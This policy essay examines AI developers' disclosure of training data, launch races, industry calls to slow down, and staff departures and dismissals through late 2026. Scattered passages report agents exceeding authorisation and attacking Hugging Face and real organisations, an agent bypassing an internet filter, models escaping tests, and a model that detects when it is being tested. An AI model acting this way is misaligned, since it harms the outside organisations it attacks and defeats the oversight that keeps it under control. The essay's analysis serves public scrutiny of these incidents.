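The risk of misuse is a weak argument for keeping training data secret. A criminal gains very little from knowing which websites a model learned from. Without disclosure, writers can't find out whether a company used their work, and regulators can't check the data for private information. Researchers also need the data to tell whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Readers know only from OpenAI's own disclosure that it accidentally trained GPT-4 on parts of one benchmark and left that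 benchmark out of its results. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed such overlap.

European law now requires a public summary of training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Four of the five summaries they reviewed from other developers met the required standard. Some came from small teams with far less money, so cost is a poor excuse for not publishing a summary.

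Whether to publish training methods is harder to judge. Publication would help careless developers as well as careful ones, so OpenAI's safety argument has some force here. Its GPT-4 report proposed a compromise in which selected outsiders would see more details and advise on what to publish. The evaluators of 2026 come closer to this, but even METR's access at Anthropic excludes the models' architecture.

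More disclosure won't solve every problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares a secret formula for predicting reoffending, which any statistician could check if its owner released it, with a model that can detect when it is being tested. Rost argues that even full access to the second model's weights and training records would not settle whether it is safe. The argument rests on six cases that Rost rated alone, and Rost offers it as a hypothesis. It is a reason to develop better tests alongside disclosure, but it does not justify the omissions in GPT-4's report, since OpenAI knew the model's size and where its data came from and could have included both.

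## Pace: launches that speed rivals up and calls to slow down

Rivals can see what a company launches, so a launch can change how fast they work even if the company keeps its methods secret. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support, but all four companies kept building more capable models.

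### Why a launch spreads faster than a call

Suppose a company has a chatbot that still makes mistakes. Launching it now would do the company 8 units of harm through complaints and embarrassment, and three more months of work would cut that to 2. While no competitor has a chatbot on the market, waiting does no other harm, so the company waits. Then a rival launches, and the company loses customers worth 5 units a month. Waiting three months would now do 17 units of harm, 15 from lost customers and 2 from complaints and embarrassment, so the company launches at once and accepts the 8.

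The rival didn't have to persuade anybody. Its launch showed that people wanted the product and gave other companies more to lose by waiting. A launch like this affects even companies that don't care about the leader's opinions. A call to slow down doesn't change what companies lose by waiting, so it affects only those that already wanted to slow down and trust the others to join them.

### What Google had built and held back

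Google researchers had a chatbot called Meena by early 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, by 2021. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives repeatedly rejected proposals to release the technology, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of its main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google also had commercial reasons to wait. It earned most of its money from ads beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for ads.

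OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. In December The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". That month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, still defended Google's caution to staff because, they said, it had more of a reputation to lose than a start-up. By January the company was planning more than 20 new AI products for the year. The newspaper reported that Google had also set up a faster route through its ethics reviews and intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

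Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft presented one for its search engine, Bing, that ran on an early version of GPT-4. Both had obvious faults. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters pointed out the mistake. Bing's chatbot misstated a clothing company's accounts in its launch demonstration. In long conversations, it threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five exchanges.

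Bard opened to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tried it beforehand had called it "a pathological liar", and that the manager in charge of AI ethics reviews had overruled her team's finding that it was not ready. She said she had told senior leaders about the risks, and that they had approved a limited launch.

### Did ChatGPT start the race?

ChatGPT's effect on Google is unusually well documented. Journalists described the change of policy as it happened, and in October 2025 Pichai publicly credited OpenAI with going first. He also said that Google's own chatbot was not yet good enough to release, and that Google would probably have launched one a few months later anyway. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by only months. It had a more lasting effect on how much risk Google would accept in a product.

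OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft was already testing a chatbot in Bing before ChatGPT appeared. So ChatGPT can't have given Microsoft the idea, though it may have made the company hurry more. The New York Times found an internal email in which a Microsoft executive wrote that it would be a fatal error, at that moment, to worry about things the company could fix later.

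OpenAI also thought it was responding to competitors. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to The Atlantic, rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to launch ChatGPT quickly. Anthropic's restraint therefore did not delay the race and may have slightly hastened it, since OpenAI could not count on Anthropic to keep holding the model back.

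Companies were also spending heavily on large language models well before ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and by April 2022 Google had trained PaLM, which was three times the size of GPT-3. ChatGPT turned a contest between research groups into a contest for customers, in which investors watched launch dates. OpenAI could do this without a big technical lead because it was the first to release such a chatbot to the public, although Google already had a comparable one.

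### Less time for tests

Later launches had similar effects. When DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. That November, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro, and Altman declared a code red of his own. He moved staff from projects such as advertising to improving ChatGPT, and GPT-5.2 came out less than two weeks later. OpenAI said it had been working on the model for months, so the code red accounts for the change in priorities more than for the release date.

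The clearest evidence that competition reduced safety work comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups now had days to examine a new model, instead of the months they once had. One person had six months to test GPT-4, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. The sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its checks for catastrophic risks.

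OpenAI has a point, because a program can now run in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, and nobody could have found those in a week. Testing time was still too short in 2026, when SecureBio got four working days with GPT-6 Astra.

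### The open letter of 2023

The best-known early call to slow down came from outside the leading companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. No leading developer announced such a pause.

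A six-month pause would probably have left OpenAI in the lead even if no other developer had joined, because GPT-4 stayed ahead for 50 weeks. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he also criticised the letter calling for the pause as lacking technical detail. When a leading developer made a similar call in 2026, leads lasted only weeks.

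### The pauses of 2026

Accidents did more than letters to interrupt training. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on a computer with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face during a security test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

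On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Each company had just discovered that its own models were attacking strangers, which was enough reason to pause whether or not the other did. Neither company visibly lost its position by pausing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI, which had been slightly behind when it paused, retook the lead two days later with Astra.

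On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, broadly defined. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to that agent, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

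OpenAI gave up more by shelving a finished flagship than any leader has given up for restraint since GPT-2. Google and Anthropic both released new flagships by November. Neither visibly waited for OpenAI, but they had no particular reason to, because the fault was only in OpenAI's model. Whatever OpenAI lost by pausing, it stayed at the frontier, and GPT-6.2 Astra was competing for first place by November.

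### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, between OpenAI's two pauses. He wrote that Anthropic had always tried to create a race to the top. He had now concluded that this was not enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents of that kind could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the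 time well.

Pacing, as he described it, does not mean stopping. His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

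Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down, but both depend on the first, which makes it possible to check whether a company is doing what it says. The first step is also the easiest for a developer to take, and the only one that another company copied.

### Endorsements, promises and actions

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI. The only specific commitment in his post, which Financial Express reproduces in *‘We must slow the pace’*, concerns evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The most capable models would then still be in use inside the companies,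 where the Hugging Face attack began.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, as Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected the idea outright. So did Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI developers buy, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

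| | View of a slowdown | Promise | Action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agrees | Evaluators with employee-like access | Narrower access for four assessors; a training pause and a shelved release, both after problems with its own models |
| Google DeepMind | Supports | Outside auditor or evaluator, under the White House accord | Gave vetted partners Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before the public |
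| Meta | Sees no need for one across the industry | As Google | Delayed one Muse model |
| xAI | Agrees, but doubts research will slow | As Google | No public sign of a slowdown |
| US government | Opposes | None on pace | Arranged a voluntary accord on controls and audits |

The right-hand column contains no decision, even by Amodei's own company, Anthropic, to improve models more slowly because he asked. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. A company can release models while slowing the research behind them, so the launch does not prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice. But it gave rivals no reason to think that the pace had changed.

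### Why companies can't simply agree

Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without examining its effects. Good intentions are a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it and refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

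European law bars competitors from agreeing to limit "technical development." In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. That agreement kept cars dirtier than they needed to be, so a regulator might be more lenient toward one that made AI safer, but no company's lawyers could promise that in advance.

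Any developer can still legally slow down by itself or publish its safety methods, and American law protects competitors who lobby together for regulation. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned agreement, or ask Congress for an exemption. Both routes depend on a government whose president had just refused to slow down, so for now the law is a real obstacle to Amodei's second step.

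### METR measures Anthropic's pace

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside look so far at how fast a leading developer is moving. The assessment made it easier to judge whether Anthropic was going first.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

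The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. One possible explanation it offers for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

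Overall, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear definition of success, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI in research. On the simplest reading of that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

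Staff reported a much larger effect, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Both figures can be roughly right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the project takes 54% of the original time, so it is only 1.8 times as fast.

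METR also found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would halt the acceleration within a year. It has limited confidence in this, because its view changed several times as more data arrived. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Much of this surprised people who follow the field closely. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Public models' scores had shown a weaker trend. METR's estimate is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic had trained since the summer but not released.

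### What Anthropic redacted, and its reply

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. This right was broader than the one Anthropic accepted for its embedded evaluators in October, which was limited to narrow categories. Anthropic describes the two arrangements as separate.

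Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety framework, replied to METR in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he thought that explaining what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster.

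The second part of that argument has merit, because a leader that reveals how to double the pace of research does more to speed up its rivals than any product launch could. But public readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the world or the company's sales. Showing the full report to a government would avoid this problem, and thezvi suggests that Congress should demand it.

METR disclosed other weak points in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

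The dispute over Anthropic's August Risk Report is more damaging. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

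The figure matters because a doubling of speed is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had described this pressure on a company's judgement, and it evidently remained after the pause commitment was removed.

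McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace within weeks, including where it stands against the framework. It is unclear whether the company had done so by early December. At the end of November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but it is about the principles he wants in legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

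METR's study implies that Anthropic was accelerating when it asked everyone to slow down. This does not show that the company broke its word, because the study compares the year to October 2026 with the period before, and less than seven weeks of its fieldwork came after Amodei's essay. If anything, the study confirms his first reason for worrying.

### Does a slowdown suit the leader?

Critics often accuse leading companies of warning about AI to protect their position. Quartz made a mild version of this charge when it said that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 also read as a positioning statement. Alberto lists, but does not endorse, the view that the September essay was marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Amodei did pair it with tighter limits on selling advanced chips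 to China.

Some arithmetic supports the suspicion. If a company is seven points behind the leader on Epoch's index and improves by 14 points a year, it needs six months to reach the leader's present score. If every company halves its pace, the same company needs a year, so the leader has twice as long to sell a model that nobody else can match.

This calculation changes if AI speeds up AI research. A leader that is accelerating faster than its rivals would extend its lead by racing, and it gives up that gain by slowing down. METR's finding therefore makes Amodei's call to slow down somewhat more believable, provided that OpenAI and Google have not accelerated just as much internally.

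A leader's call to slow down also avoids the objection that defeats most others, which is that the caller wants time to catch up. People could say this of Musk when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and they soon had grounds to, because he launched his own AI company. Nobody can say it of a company that shares first place. This is the sound part of the claim that only a leader's restraint is credible.

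But a company can call for a slowdown without slowing down itself. Hermalin's model suggests that others learn from what a leader gives up, and by that measure OpenAI's shelved model was a stronger signal than Anthropic's essay. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Anthropic would slow down only if its closest rivals did so too and could prove it, because a lone halt would merely change who leads. That position is reasonable for a company seven weeks ahead or behind, but it commits Anthropic to nothing until somebody accepts the offer, and competition law is an obstacle to accepting it.

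The laws a company asks for are better evidence of its motives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed requiring outside testing of the largest models and letting the government block their release. The rules would apply only above a certain amount of computing power, so they would exempt the small companies that a cynical market leader would want to burden. They would also let officials block Anthropic's own models. The rules would still suit Anthropic better than most companies, since it already does much of the testing.

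None of this settles what Amodei intends, but his rivals only need to know whether Anthropic is actually slowing down. They can compare METR's next estimate with its current one of 1.9. If the next one is lower, they will still want to know whether Anthropic chose a slower pace or ran into an obstacle, and the evidence for that is the kind Anthropic redacted this time.

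## Staff: how hiring, departures and dissent carry norms between companies

Employees see much of what an AI company redacts, and many of them later work for a competitor. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a rival. Employees can therefore take a company's practices elsewhere. Fear of losing them can also change what the company does.

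### What a reputation is worth in hiring

Karnofsky's race to the top applies to hiring because a company with a reputation for being careful may be able to pay researchers less. Suppose a company needs 1,000 researchers, and each would accept $100,000 a year less to work somewhere careful. The company could then spend up to $100 million a year on safeguards without losing money. If only a tenth of the researchers would accept less, the saving falls to $10 million, and a less careful rival can easily outbid the company. The saving depends on what candidates believe, so good publicity may work nearly as well as good conduct until someone inside the company contradicts it.

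In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies are scared of their own staff deciding that the company is "the bad guys". He wants more employees to object, so he has a reason to stress their power, but OpenAI's staff have shown that employees do have power. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

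The staff used that power to restore a chief executive, and caution had little to do with it. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Staff who are hard to replace can evidently make a leading company reverse a decision in days, but they will make it safer only if most of them want that.

### What moved from OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei ran OpenAI's research until the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. He has since said that he wanted to pursue his own vision with people he trusted rather than keep arguing with someone else's.

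The practice that most clearly moved with them is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Chris Olah had led a group at OpenAI that studied the insides of image-recognition networks and published its findings as a series on "circuits". At Anthropic he began the same work on language models, with a new series called Transformer Circuits that started in December 2021. Neel Nanda worked on it at Anthropic and went on to lead a similar team at Google DeepMind. Being able to follow the same people through three companies is much better evidence that staff carry practices with them than two companies adopting similar policies a few months apart.

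Staff mattered less to the spread of other methods. Amodei had helped develop a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and Anthropic used it for Claude. But OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method in 2017, so anyone could have learned it from the paper. Anthropic's framework for dangerous capabilities came later, largely from outside the company.

Anthropic's founders also took with them from OpenAI the ability to build powerful models. Tom Brown had been the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked out how a model's performance improves with its size and computing power. OpenAI's former staff created its closest competitor, so it is hard to say whether their departure made the industry more careful overall.

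When researchers change companies, caution can also become concentrated at one firm instead of spreading. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a rushed launch, and 15 of those 30 leave for a firm that has 40 researchers, ten of them objectors. The share of objectors falls from 30% to 18% at the old company and rises from 25% to 45% at the new one. If the old company has the most powerful model, that model is now in the hands of a less cautious staff.

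Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May, wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also left for Anthropic in August, but 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* reports that he wanted to concentrate on alignment (making AI do what people intend) and denied that OpenAI had failed to support such work. Six months later, Schulman moved to a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A move to a company with a better reputation for safety is weak evidence about the old employer unless the person gives a reason.

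### Safety, money or prestige?

The best public data on employee retention comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers using public information on more than 650 million people. Its *State of Talent Report* (2025) gives the share of employees still at each company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
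| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favour.

These figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's advantage in attracting and keeping staff. If the ratio counts moves without adjusting for company size, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers, the ratio would have been three to one even if engineers at both companies were equally willing to switch. The retention figures cover people who joined by about mid-2023, when Anthropic was small and recruits were more likely to know the founders or share their views. Career data also can't show why people left.

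Money explains part of the pattern. Anthropic's valuation rose about fifteenfold, from about $4 billion in spring 2023 to $61.5 billion two years later, while OpenAI's rose about tenfold. Leaving before one's shares vested could be very expensive at either company, especially Anthropic. But Google's shares rose far less and DeepMind kept almost as many people, while Meta paid well and kept the fewest. Some DeepMind staff had little choice, since Business Insider reported in 2025 that the company's British contracts could bar people who left from joining a rival for up to a year.

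In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire the field's best researchers, reportedly offering some of them $100 million or more. Of the first 11 recruits it announced internally, seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Anthropic's staff may have been harder to tempt, but OpenAI was larger and led in capabilities, so Meta may have wanted its people more. A reputation for safety probably helps Anthropic keep staff, but nobody can tell how much without data on the offers people turned down.

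The hires may have changed Meta as well. Shengjia Zhao, one of the seven, became Meta's chief AI scientist, and a year later the company published a surprisingly thorough safety report on Muse Spark 1.1. People used to OpenAI's system cards may have brought the habit of publishing such reports with them, but this is a guess, since there is no public account of who at Meta pushed for the report.

### The right to criticise a former employer

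In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents containing such terms and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was releasing former staff from the promise, except where it bound both sides.

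Anthropic began removing similar terms from its own contracts on 1 June. McCandlish said the company had routinely put them in severance agreements but had never tied them to shares, and that it would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use such terms to discourage public warnings about safety. The leader's scandal, which one employee and a journalist had exposed, thus helped change a rival's conduct.

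On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. No leading company is known to have accepted all four requests.

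Former staff have had more success when they appealed to officials with legal authority. In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees and a group of supporters asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's non-profit from giving up control (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*). Both officials had the power to block the plan, which other groups had also opposed. The next month, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

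### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger group of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published at the end of July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They warned that automated AI research could advance too fast for people to control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for managing the pace of that research.

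Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the employees' open letter as a demand to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts 1,224 signatories and points out that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a change of pace now.

That modest request attracted people who disagreed about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among the signatories Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panic. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter in statements to CNN. Meta declined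 to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

The open letter is hard to call dissent, since the signatories include a chief executive and their employers approve. They asked the government to act but asked nothing of their own companies, so signing carried little risk. Still, the idea spread quickly between companies. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the word "pacing" in this sense, according to a later letter by her and two colleagues. Seven weeks after the open letter, the head of Anthropic used the word in the title of his essay.

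Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, read METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and resigned days later with a widely shared public warning. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon afterwards. Both companies had supported the July letter before Coxon resigned, so he can't have given them the idea, but he made it harder for them to do nothing beyond supporting the letter.

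### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

Korbak and Balesni co-led the 2025 appeal to keep models' reasoning traces readable, and they brought that cause with them when they later joined OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written their own version. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

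On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more capable but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began looking for a leak, and by Balesni's account its investigators suspected Greenblatt was the source. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. The researchers say they received no written explanation.

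| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

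OpenAI disputes this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once. A spokeswoman said that Wang's access was not itself the problem and that using Signal, though not approved, was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

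Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. In its favour, OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open criticism. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes Korbak writing on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written the day before that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and both men kept their jobs until the search for a leak.

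But a search for leaks naturally begins with people who talk to outsiders, and at OpenAI those included the people arguing for outside scrutiny. Even a fair investigation could therefore frighten the staff whom evaluators most need to hear from. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable for someone who had watched these dismissals and didn't know which rule the three had broken.

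Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though it was narrower in scope than METR had wanted. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November, and it is unclear whether they got any.

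### California's case against OpenAI's culture

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that it could not contain them, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

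These are the state's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

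That reply is partly persuasive. Google, Meta and Anthropic, which have quite different reputations, have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so the accident alone can't prove that OpenAI's culture caused it. How OpenAI treated people who saw the danger coming is more relevant.

### When a warning meets a launch date

Months before the attack, two employees warned OpenAI's executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no further security measures. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries this account by The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes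 such reports seriously and needs to move faster on security.

In some ways OpenAI's culture worked here. Two people noticed a serious problem, felt able to tell senior executives and got an answer. But neither could delay a test, and the people who could had a release date to meet.

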